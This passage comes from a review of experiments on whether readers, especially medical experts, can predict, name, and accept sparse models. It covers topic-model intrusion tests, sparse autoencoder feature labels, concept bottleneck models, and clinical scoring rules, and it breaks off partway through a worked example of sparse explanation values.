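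The explanations were bar charts of each variable's importance, taken from one of four sources: ridge regression weights, lasso weights, SHAP values, or random numbers, which served as a placebo. SHAP is a popular method that divides a complicated model's prediction among its input variables. The researchers also used two versions of the data. The dense version had 19 numerical variables, and the sparse version added eight more, six of which coded categories as zeros and ones. "Sparse" here describes the data, not the model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

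| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |

The ranking of the three real methods reversed between the two versions. On dense data, they performed similarly and barely better than the placebo. On sparse data, SHAP did far better than both linear models, which did worse than random bars.

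Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown random bars scored high because they chose the model with the smaller error on the example, which the screen also showed. This rule would have been right for 5 of the 10 dense examples and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, close to the observed 49.5% and 60.2%. If they are right, the weights of the lasso and the ridge regression led people away from a crude rule that would have given them more correct answers. The number of variables in the chart, which ranged from 1 to 19, made no detectable difference. So the advantage short models had in the apartment experiments did not carry over to this task, even though the participants and the subject were similar.

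Predicting an output is also easier than knowing how to change it. Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to alter one property of a wine so that the network's output would change. Those who had learned from weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, and those who had learned from trees 26.8%. In the alien experiments, participants took longer and made more errors on questions about a changed fact than on simple predictions. A patient who asks how to lower her risk is asking this harder kind of question, and a good score in forward simulation is weak evidence that her physician could answer it from the model.

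These experiments also have not tested the readers sparse models are usually meant for. Nearly all participants were laypeople, and the specialists at the bank knew about AI, not the subject of any particular model. A cardiologist might find a blood pressure model easier to remember than a layperson would. But she might also predict its output less accurately if she assumed that it accounted for what she knows, as people did when they expected the hidden model to allow for the unusual apartment.

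Even a perfect score would show only that a participant can predict the model's output. A participant who had mastered the two-variable apartment model would know that a third bathroom adds $350,000 to its prediction, but would be wrong to conclude that it adds that much to the value of a small apartment. Likewise, a physician could apply the clinic's formula for home blood pressure correctly in every case and still tell her patients that nervous people have lower blood pressure at home.

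## Whether experts can say what a sparse factor or feature means

The physician who misjudged nervous patients knew what nervousness was, but to understand a factor or a learned feature, most readers have to rely on the name someone gave it. A short list of features hardly helps if another expert would have chosen different names, or if the names give the wrong idea of when the features are active.

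Researchers test names and groupings in four main ways:

| Test | What the reader does | Score | What guessing gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Picks the one item of six that doesn't belong | Share of readers who pick it | 17% |
| Free labelling | Writes a name without seeing anyone else's | Agreement between readers | Depends on how many names are in use |
| Coherence rating | Rates how well the items belong together | Average rating | Unknown until someone rates meaningless groups |
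| Activation prediction | Reads a label and predicts which new texts activate the feature | Share of correct predictions | 50% if half of the texts do |

### Spotting the intruder

The intrusion test comes from research on topic models, which describe a collection of documents by a set of topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. A topic resembles a factor, and its most probable words resemble the input variables with the largest loadings. Users of these models typically assumed that the topics meant something. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested the assumption on Mechanical Turk workers:

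1. Choose a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.

The intruder has to be probable in another topic because people might otherwise pick it out just for being rare.

Suppose the invented clinic analyses the words in its patient notes. One factor has its largest loadings on insulin, glucose, metformin, retinopathy and foot ulcer, and another has a large loading on inhaler. The test item could be

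retinopathy, glucose, inhaler, foot ulcer, insulin, metformin

A physician recognises diabetes, its treatment and its complications, and picks "inhaler" as the odd one out. A reader without medical training may know that insulin and glucose go together but could easily pick "foot ulcer". The score depends on the readers as well as the factor, so a factor that fails with crowdworkers might pass with physicians.

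If six of eight physicians pick "inhaler", the factor scores 75%. A panel this small can produce a good score by luck. When eight people guess, three or more of them find the intruder about 13% of the time, so if a model had fifty meaningless factors, about six or seven would score 37.5% or better.

In a companion test, people see a document and four topics, and pick the topic that doesn't belong to the document. Chang and colleagues used both tests to compare three kinds of topic model. They found that models that predicted new text better could have less meaningful topics. Until then, analysts had usually chosen between topic models by how well the models predicted new text.

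Because tests with people are slow, researchers started computing coherence from how often a topic's top words occur together in a large body of text. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle et al., 2021) compared these scores with intrusion tests and human ratings for one classical and two neural topic models. One model came out ahead on the automated scores in cases where the human tests showed no clear winner.

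Intrusion tests are also a weak test of sparsity, since readers see only the top of the list. A topic with five related words at the top and a thousand unrelated words below would get the same score as a topic with only the five. Nor can analysts use the test to choose between rotations. In the sparse version of the questionnaire, fatigue is a good intruder among worry, tension and restlessness. In the dense version, general distress loads equally on all six items, so the analyst would have to take an intruder from outside the questionnaire, perhaps "back pain" or "itching". Readers would probably spot the intruder in both versions, because anxiety and distress are both familiar ideas.

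### Naming a factor without help

People can find an intruder without being able to say what the other five items have in common. Free labelling directly tests whether experts can say what a factor means. Several experts name each factor independently, and the analyst checks whether they agree.

Agreement is easiest to score if the experts choose from a fixed list of names. Suppose two physicians assign each of 20 factors to one of five areas of medicine and agree on 14. If both use the five areas equally often, they would agree on 20% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

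κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.63

When experts name factors in free text, someone has to judge whether two names, such as "anxiety" and "nervous tension", mean the same thing. To estimate how often names would match by chance, the analyst can mix in pairs of names that belong to different factors, without telling the judge. If the judge also accepts many of those pairs, the names are too vague to tell the factors apart.

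Readers can agree perfectly on a name and still be wrong, because they can share a habit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked people to describe learned features of a small language model. They often named a feature after a subject, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Physicians would likewise agree on calling the first factor of the sparse questionnaire "anxiety", even if general distress and the contrast had produced the answers.

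### Disease groupings from health records

Joyce Ho and colleagues (2014) developed Limestone, a method that summarizes a three-way table of patients, diagnoses and medications with a limited number of sparse factors. Each factor is a group of diagnoses and medications that tend to occur in the same patients. They applied the method to the records of 31,815 patients of an American health system, and a medical expert judged 41 of the top 50 factors (82%) to be clinically meaningful.

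The 82% is encouraging but hard to interpret without a baseline. Many older patients have high blood pressure, high cholesterol and a prescription for a statin, so a random list of common diagnoses and drugs might also look meaningful to a physician. A stricter test would mix the groupings with random lists of equally common entries and with lists from a dense factorisation cut to the same length, without telling the physician which was which. It would also need more than one physician, since a single judge can't show whether experts agree.

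Rubik (2015), a later method, builds existing medical knowledge into the factorisation and discourages the groupings from overlapping. This should make the results easier to recognise. But it also makes a physician's approval weaker evidence that the data contain the grouping, because the analysts built some of what the physician already knows into the factorisation.

Finale Doshi-Velez, Byron Wallace and Ryan Adams argued in *Graph-Sparse LDA* (2015) that even sparse topics are often hard to interpret because the vocabulary is so large. Their topic model uses an ontology, a map of how concepts in a field relate. Suppose a sparse topic consists of twelve diagnosis codes, each for a different form of epilepsy. A reader would have to work out what all twelve share. The ontology already places them under "epilepsy", so Graph-Sparse LDA can summarise the topic with that one concept. On two biomedical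 data sets, the model gave short summaries and predicted as well as the best existing methods.

A neurologist already knows the concept "epilepsy", unlike the made-up variable z, so she doesn't have to learn anything new to understand the shortened list. But an ontology contains only concepts that the field already has. If a topic reflected an undiscovered link between diseases from different branches of the ontology, Graph-Sparse LDA could not summarise it with a single concept.

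### Rating neurons and sparse features

Coherence ratings mean little without a comparison, so Marks and colleagues had people rate both single neurons and sparse autoencoder features from the same language model. For each neuron or feature, raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched it off, and example texts with the active tokens shaded. They wrote a description of it and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

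Some units were chosen at random. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task, either choosing between singular and plural verbs or telling professors from nurses by their biographies.

| Units | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on the choice of verb | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on telling professors from nurses | 36.0 | 81.5 |

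The 20-point gap between random neurons and random features is good evidence that sparsity helps readers make sense of a unit. Still, the random features' rating of 52.8 is only the middle of the scale, and the 81.5 rating applies only to 30 selected features. Selection alone doesn't explain that higher rating, because choosing the most influential neurons barely changed their ratings.

Marks and colleagues call the readers crowdworkers, but they recruited them from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Such readers have probably seen many learned features and may know what a good one is supposed to look like. Their high ratings don't show that a physician or a linguist would rate the features as highly.

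The biography task also tested whether the researchers' readings of the features were useful. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 features that influenced its answers, read the texts on which each was active, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, including one that promoted language associated with women. They switched off all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

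| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answers that match gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features switched off after reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features switched off using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons switched off using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |

Choosing features by reading them worked as well as choosing them with the help of labelled data. The researchers tried the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The result with features is more convincing than any rating, since a wrong reading would have damaged the classifier. But the judgments only had to be coarse, because a reader can switch off the right features by knowing whether each one concerns the job or something else, without having an exact name for it.

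### When coherence improves and descriptions do not

Sparsity can make a group look more coherent without making it much easier to describe. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Each model has 20 components that score the answers and a router that decides, from the user's prompt, how much each component counts. They trained one version with three extra penalties. The first concentrates the router's weight on a few components per prompt, the second ensures that every component gets used, and the third makes the components' scores differ from one another.

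Five annotators, all with at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics, looked at five randomly chosen components from each model. For each component, they read the ten prompts where the router gave it the most weight and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the prompts shared a pattern. They then read a description written by a language model and rated how well it captured the pattern.

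The sparse version got the highest average on both ratings. Its lead over every other version was statistically significant for coherence but not for description quality. With so few components and annotators, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement in description quality. Still, a reader who can see that ten prompts belong together may need a good description before she can use the component.

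Sparsity alone also does not explain the gain in coherence. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used prompts from four known categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They assigned each component the most common category among its top prompts, then measured the share of its top 50 test prompts in that category. The table shows single training runs with different penalties.

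| Penalties | Share in the component's category |
|---|---|
| None | 74.4% |
| Sparse routing and balanced use | 43.2% |
| Sparse routing, balanced use and different scores | 85.6% |

Academic prompts made up 41% of the test set, so a component labelled "academic" that received prompts at random would score about 41%. Sparse routing without the penalty for similar scores did hardly better than that, and did worse than routing with no penalty at all. Single runs vary, but the pattern suggests that sending each prompt to only a few components is not enough, and that training must also push the router to send different kinds of prompt to different components.

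### Predicting activity from a label

Activation prediction is the strictest of the four tests, because a label must help readers with texts that its author never saw. In the version used in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person sees texts that activate a feature, with the active words highlighted, and summarises in at most 30 words what they have in common. The person then gets 15 new texts and marks those that should activate the feature. A language model can take the same test.

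In the printed example, the label is about words for round or circular shapes. Five of the new texts mention something round, such as a crater or the rim of a watch. Another mentions the eleventh round of a racing series, which distinguishes readers who understood the label from those who only look for the word "round". The remaining texts have nothing to do with roundness and are easy to rule out.

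Such easy negatives inflate the score. If a feature is active on 5 of 15 texts, someone who marks no text as active is right about 67% of the time. The score is therefore meant to be compared with the share of texts on which the feature is inactive, and a score of 90% means less when the feature is inactive on most texts than when it is inactive on half.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, gave this test to medical experts. The researchers, who work at the French online healthcare company Doctolib, wanted to explain why a medical search engine returns a particular document. Their search engine turns each question or document into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list using 64 active features out of 3,072. A language model then labels each feature from the passages and questions that activate it most.

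Five clinicians who work with the company saw the labels of 30 features, each with a passage. Half of the passages activated the feature they were paired with. The clinicians rated from 1 to 4 how sure they were that the feature would be active. Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the ratings, which gave the right answer for 27 of the 30 passages, compared with 15 expected from guessing. In all three errors, the passage did activate the feature.

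This is one of the few tests of learned features with readers from the field that the features describe, and the result is far above chance. Three things make it less impressive than "90% correct" sounds:

- The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores, the best 2% of the dictionary. A language model had already passed much the same test on them.
- The 27 correct answers are those of a panel. If five readers were each right 75% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time. Real clinicians probably share some errors, so each of them may have done better than 75%, but a single physician using the search engine would have no panel to ask.
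- Thirty passages are few. With 27 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

The automated results for a wider range of features are much weaker. MedGemma, a language model for medicine, read each label and estimated the probability that the feature would be active on a text. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the truth on texts from the training collection, and of 0.23 to 0.33 on five other collections. The correlation for the clinicians was 0.81. MedGemma may be worse at the task, since the researchers used a small version of it, but how the clinicians' features were selected probably explains a good part of the difference. The automated test was also lenient, because it counted a feature as active only if it was among the 20 strongest of the 64 on that text. This excluded the weaker activations, where a label is most likely to fail.

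The clinicians saw no dense features. The automated test included them, and on every collection the sparse features scored higher than both the original 1,024 dimensions and the features of a dense network trained for the same search task. Clinicians would therefore probably find dense dimensions harder to interpret too. Showing them 30 of the best dense dimensions alongside the 30 sparse features would have tested this.

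### Labels that sound right

A feature's label can be easy to understand and still describe the feature poorly. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's search examples, the question is how kidney stones affect quality of life. The four features that best separate a good answer from a bad one are labeled "quality of life", "kidney stones", "kidney disease" and "pandemic impact". The last is active on both the question and the right answer, although neither is about a pandemic. Perhaps the feature responds to any text about how something affects people's lives, and the texts used to label it happened to be about COVID-19. A physician who trusted the label would think the search engine had mixed up two subjects, even though it had found the right passage.

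Their other example shows labels at their most useful. Someone asks which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need. The search engine ranks a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scores well on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" but has no activation on "infant health", so a physician can see at once that it concerns the wrong patients. Even here, the four labelled features account for only 53% of the acne passage's similarity to the question and 35% of the correct passage's, and dozens of other features make up the rest.

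Longer descriptions don't necessarily lead to better predictions. Bouchacourt and Brison also tried labels that only listed characteristic words, such as "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised". MedGemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.439 with the truth when it was given these lists and 0.440 when it was given full descriptions. The correlation fell to 0.308 when it saw example texts instead of a label, so a good summary evidently helps, even if it is only a list of words.

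Some labels are worse than chance at predicting which prompts use a component. One component in the preference model of Wang and colleagues has the description "asks for technical advice, architectural design, or problem-solving in software engineering and IT". A language model judged which of 200 prompts fitted this description, and its judgments had a correlation of −0.19 with the weight that the router gave the component, so prompts that fitted the label were somewhat less likely to use it. Labels can also fail to distinguish components. Two of the 20 descriptions are about requests for illegal or harmful activities and differ mainly in whether they add "sexually explicit" or "unethical".

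The usual prediction test can also miss feature absorption, which occurs, for example, when a feature for the word "short" activates in place of the "starts with S" feature on that word. Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a penalty designed to prevent this, and their absorption score was 0.07, compared with 0.19 for a standard design. Both had an interpretability score of 0.93 on the prediction test, so a reader who saw only that score could not tell that the "starts with S" label had many more exceptions in the standard design.

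### Names chosen in advance

Concept bottleneck models seem to avoid the labelling problem because they use concepts that people have already named. They first score an image on each concept, such as "black wings" or "red bill" for a photograph of a bird, then classify the image from those scores. Sparse versions use only a few concepts per image, which keeps the explanation short.

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) checked whether the names accurately described the images. It used photographs of 200 bird species for which people had recorded the presence or absence of 312 attributes. Some models learned the attributes from these records, while others used a general vision-language model to judge how well an image matched each attribute's name. The table shows three of the models, with the number of active concepts calculated from the reported sparsity.

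| Source of concept scores and type of sparsity | Active concepts per image | Active concepts that are true of the bird | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, L1 penalty | 6 | 18% | 58.7% |
| Vision-language model, L0 penalty | 51 | 15% | 76.6% |
| Recorded attributes, random switches | 12 | 53% | 69.6% |

The first model gives the shortest explanations, but on average only about one of its six concepts is true of the bird. Two birds that Panousis and Marcos illustrate have 28 and 30 true attributes, so picking concepts at random would be right about 9% of the time. The model can still identify most species because a concept score only has to differ between species, whether or not it measures what its name describes. For example, a "red bill" score may be a good sign of a particular species of blackbird even if the bird's bill isn't red.

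They then showed 50 people 30 images each, with the active concepts and how much each one counted for or against the model's answer. Participants rated whether the model had classified each image correctly, on a scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". The average rating for a model was a measure of trust.

| Property of the model | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Share of active concepts that are true | 0.94 |
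| Sparsity | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Accuracy | −0.47 (not significant) |
| Clarity, a combination of all three | 0.97 |

Leaving sparsity out of the combined measure did not lower its correlation with trust. People evidently cared whether the concepts fitted the bird, and a short list of wrong concepts did not make them trust the model. However, the correlations are across models, and the reported p-values imply that there were only eight. The study also measured how confident people were in the model, not how often their judgments were right. The negative correlation with accuracy suggests that these can differ, since a model with believable concepts may still get the species wrong.

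### Judges that are not people

Jin and colleagues gave three annotators the same prediction test as GPT-5-mini to see whether the model judges labels as people do. On average, the annotators' predictions matched the model's for 97.3% of the texts, but many of those texts were easy negatives, on which almost any two readers would agree. The features' scores from people and from the model had an average correlation of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the annotators. GPT-5-mini is therefore a reasonable substitute for people when estimating an average over many features, but it is less reliable for deciding whether a particular feature has a good label.

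Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistakes. Scores from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the autoencoder design. Bouchacourt and Brison compared three smaller models, two of them from the same family, and found correlations between 0.49 and 0.83 when the models read full descriptions. None of these comparisons shows how a clinician would have judged an ordinary feature, since the five clinicians saw only the best ones.

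Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid language-model judges by using records of what people saw in each image. They look for the learned features whose activity best matches a recorded attribute, and allow several features to share one attribute. For example, suppose 20 of 100 birds have a striped belly. One feature is active on 15 birds, including 12 of the 20. Another is active on 10 different birds, including 6 of the remaining 8. Their measure of fit is the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct activations divided by the sum of all activations and all true cases:

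first feature alone: 2 × 12 / (15 + 20) = 0.69

both features together: 2 × 18 / (25 + 20) = 0.80

The pair fits better, although neither feature alone means "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues correct for chance matches, which are more common in larger dictionaries, by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Klotz and colleagues' second test uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a striped belly. If the matched features represent stripes on the belly, they should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. A feature that matched only because striped birds tend to sit in reeds would not respond. Of all the measures they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the recorded attributes better but tended to respond less well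 to the changed images, so medium-sized ones were the best compromise.

This method can test thousands of features without anyone having to interpret them, but only against attributes that someone has recorded. If a radiologist believes that a feature has picked up an unknown sign of cancer, the annotations won't include that sign. To test her belief, she would have to show other radiologists images that activate the feature and see whether they can recognise the sign in new ones.

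## Whether experts accept and prefer sparse models

An expert who can predict a sparse model's output and name its parts may still refuse to use it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates three properties that people often call interpretability. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, which is roughly what forward simulation measures. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the reader's prior knowledge, and more plausible if a reader is more likely to accept it. For example, the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable, because anyone can apply it but it contradicts what everyone knows. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is justifiable,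 but it would hardly satisfy someone who wanted a forecast explained.

An expert's willingness to use a model also depends on more than whether she finds it convincing. A physician may find the clinic's two-variable formula for blood pressure entirely convincing and never use it, because she can measure the pressure with a cuff. She may also follow a score she finds odd because her hospital requires it.

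### Short rules that neurologists rejected

An early study, *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997), compared how a model's length and its agreement with prior knowledge affect whether experts accept it. A program learned to distinguish people with early signs of dementia from healthy people using their age, sex, education and answers to two standard tests of memory and orientation. It produced decision lists, which are if-then rules that a doctor checks in order until one applies.

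The lists were short, averaging 4.65 conditions, but on average 2.13 of these used a variable in the opposite direction from the one doctors expect. One list began by classifying patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. Pazzani and colleagues then added monotonicity constraints, which let the program use each variable only in the expected direction, so a wrong answer could count only towards impairment. The new lists averaged 4.30 conditions and had no violations, and their accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 90.6% before.

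Two neurologists each read 16 lists of either kind in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow them when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |

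Neurologist 1 had worked with the project for about a year and knew its aim. Neurologist 2 did not know the aim and gave the short lists with violations almost the lowest possible rating. Removing the violations raised the ratings, but an average of 2.38 is still far from acceptance. The lists also varied little in length, so the study could not show whether a neurologist would prefer five conditions to fifty. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, published online in 2018, covers dementia screening and a second medical problem, and also found that experts were, on average, more willing to use rules learned with the constraints.

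Accuracy was a poor guide to which lists made sense. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every constraint, so that, for example, greater age counted as a sign of health, the lists were still right 88.1% of the time. This is another case of the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit the data about equally well. A program that selects only for fit won't favor the models in that set that a neurologist would follow.

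### When readers prefer longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues directly tested how a rule's length affects its plausibility. They used 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. These topics were familiar enough for people to understand the rules, but not so familiar that they could tell which were true. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. For instance, one short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer rule in that pair required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 1,002 judgments of which rule was more plausible, on a five-point scale.

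The table shows the rank correlation between extra length and plausibility. In a second round, new participants first had to answer questions that tested whether they understood "and".

| Subject | Pairs | First round | After the test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | |
| Quality of life | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred the longer rule for two topics, quality of life and mushrooms, and did not prefer the shorter rule for any topic. Part of this preference may have come from misreading "and", which adds people in "he invited friends and colleagues" but excludes cases when it adds a condition to a rule. For quality of life, the preference disappeared among people who had passed the test. It remained for mushrooms, but that result depends on only ten pairs of rules, however many people judged them.

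In a third round, participants also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. For example, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). Plausibility rose with the percentage (a correlation of 0.24) but not with the number of films (−0.08). Extra conditions often raise the percentage by narrowing a rule to a few cases, so people who ignore the number of cases will tend to favour longer rules with less support.

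These were laypeople, but some evidence suggests that people want more detail when they know the subject. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a 2011 study in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models more comprehensible for data on labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models more comprehensible for data on contact lenses, which they probably knew little about. In 1993, Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred a model that listed a weight for every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

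*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) showed 14 clinicians explanations of three predictions about the risks of pregnancy in Bangladesh. In 30 of 42 responses, the clinicians preferred an explanation that combined rules with SHAP values. This preference was weakest for the high-risk case (8 of 14, compared with 11 of 14 for each of the others). All the clinicians had less than five years of clinical experience.

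Experts' preferences are also imperfect evidence of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 pairwise comparisons by clinicians. Length, clarity and completeness accounted for 51.7% of the explained part of their preferences, and accuracy and harmlessness for 48.3%. In urology, the first three accounted for 66.4%. Physicians could therefore prefer a longer explanation even if it is no more accurate.

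### Practitioners and simple models

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked whether people who work in a field understand simple models better than complex ones. They recruited 168 workers from American schools, who saw models that predict which pupils will fail, and 168 from real estate, who saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one simple model (a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram) and one random forest (a large collection of decision trees, shown with or without SHAP values), in random order.

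For each model, participants predicted the output for one pupil or house, named the most important variable overall, and rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the simple models and the forests in how well participants predicted the output, identified the most important variable, or felt they understood the system. Participants in both fields rated the simple models as more confusing. School workers predicted outputs best with the forest that came without SHAP values, the version that gave them the least information about the model. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the variable at its root was the most important, which was not always true.

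This doesn't mean that a forest is as easy to follow as a formula. Everyone also saw an overview of the most important variables, and for the plain forest they saw nothing else, so the "black box" came with the shortest explanation. With only one prediction per person and model, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Not all the simple models were sparse, because the regression for schools used a ridge penalty instead of the lasso. The participants rated their understanding and confusion, not whether they would adopt the model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that practitioners will find a printed formula or tree helpful just because statisticians do.

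### Why a short model can look wrong

Experts may reject a short model because it leaves out something they know matters. The clinic's two-variable formula omits salt, for example, and a physician who reads it as an account of blood pressure is right to object. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an elephant. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from any other animal, but it doesn't describe the size, the grey skin, the tusks or the ears. Penalties on length favour the shortest rule that separates the cases, while an expert may want the fuller description. One compromise is to use the short rule for predictions and list other typical signs beside it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe work from 2003 in which medical experts found rules more plausible with such "supporting factors".

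People are also less willing to accept a model when the sign or size of a weight contradicts what they know. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), one participant objected to a linear model's heavy weight on education, arguing that no one asks about a degree after 25 years of work. Such objections can expose a real fault, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but they can also be mistaken. Suppose a physician insists that nervousness can't lower blood pressure at home and has the analyst rule out a negative weight for it. The clinic's model for home pressure would then lose the suppressor variable that makes it so accurate. The constraints of Pazzani and colleagues didn't reduce accuracy in their data, but they could wherever suppressor variables matter.

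The demand for sensible signs also gives analysts an incentive to search for models that have them. The sign of a weight can depend on which other variables are in the model, a long-standing problem in studies of economic growth across countries. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) describes how analysts can add variables until the weights have the signs they want. If a hospital accepts only models whose signs agree with its doctors' views, analysts may adjust their models in this way, and readers would then find it hard to tell whether a sign reflects the evidence or the analyst's search.

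A short model can look arbitrary, too, when it uses one variable to represent a group of similar ones. According to *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), people expect physically similar variables to have weights of the same sign and comparable size. The clinic's spring model uses waist circumference but not skinfold thickness, and a physician who knows that both measure body fat will wonder why one was left out. Her objection reflects a real weakness in the model, and averaging the two measurements would address it and make the model more stable.

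### Short scores at the bedside

Doctors use very short models every day. CURB-65, a score for judging the severity of a patient's pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A confused 70-year-old with otherwise normal values scores 2. A doctor can calculate the score without a computer and check a colleague's total in seconds.

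CURB-65 avoids most of the objections above. Every item is a recognised danger sign that counts in the expected direction, and the items cover different parts of the body instead of repeating one measurement. The score leaves out many things that matter in pneumonia, but doctors use it to help make decisions and don't need it to describe the disease.

Clinicians also tell researchers that they like this format. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which produces checklists of at most six items worth one point each. Language models propose the items and discard those that make no clinical sense, while a program tests each one on patient data. On eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it 71% of the time on average, compared with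 72% for logistic regression.

Eighteen clinicians from six countries, 16 of them with at least six years of experience, compared four of these checklists with scoring sheets from FasterRisk, which can assign larger or negative points. They were not told which method had produced each score, and were asked to assume that both predicted equally well.

| Question | Preferred the checklist | Preferred the FasterRisk sheet |
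|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the reasoning in clinical guidelines? | 85% | 15% |
| Which is easier to use at the bedside under time pressure? | 71% | 29% |
| Which would you rather deploy? | 81% | 19% |

Both options were short, so the clinicians did not choose between a sparse model and a dense one. Their preference was strongest on guideline-style reasoning, which fits the neurologists' concern with prior knowledge. Arithmetic seems to have mattered less. On a five-point scale, willingness to use a score averaged 4.33 for one-point checklists and 3.89 for scores that require mental arithmetic, both well above neutral. The comparison can't separate the effect of simple points from that of familiar items. The checklist was also always "Model B", and the 72 answers to each question came from only 18 people, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent answers.

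The same clinicians gave AI-generated scores an average trust rating of 2.72 out of 5, which rose to 4.39 if someone had validated the score on 50,000 outside patients. Doctors have not always waited for validation, however. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, points out that emergency departments widely used the PECARN rule for children's head injuries before anyone had published a validation study. He also doubts that anyone ever validated Ranson's score for pancreatitis, which has been around for decades. Doctors' wide use of short scores therefore shows that they accept them, without establishing that the scores are right.

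It also doesn't show that they read the scores correctly. In *Clinical Decision Rules*, Woods, Barnes and Waggoner-Fountain describe a new intern whose 18-month-old patient was hit on the head by a baseball. The intern reasons that because the PECARN list of dangerous causes doesn't mention baseballs, the injury is low-risk and the child needs neither observation nor a scan. He treats absence from a short list as evidence of safety, which is the same mistake as reading a zero weight as proof that a variable doesn't matter. A longer list would have made this mistake less likely.

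### A short explanation for each decision

If experts want variables that a short model omits, an analyst can keep the full model and use the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) to shorten only the explanation of each decision. The version in the first section, SEV⁻, counts how many of a person's values must change to reverse the decision, where each changed value is set to that of a reference, such as a typical person who gets the opposite decision. Sun and colleagues also define SEV⁺, which starts from the reference and counts the fewest variables that must take the person's values to produce the person's decision.

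Their example is a loan application with three variables. Suppose a bank gives 3 risk points for a loan above $10,000, 2 for renting and 1 for having no degree, and refuses anyone with 3 points or more. The reference is a homeowner with a degree who wants a smaller loan. The applicant rents, has no degree and wants a large loan.

| Values taken from the applicant | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
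| None | 0 | Approved |
| Education | 1 | Approved |
| Housing | 2 | Approved |
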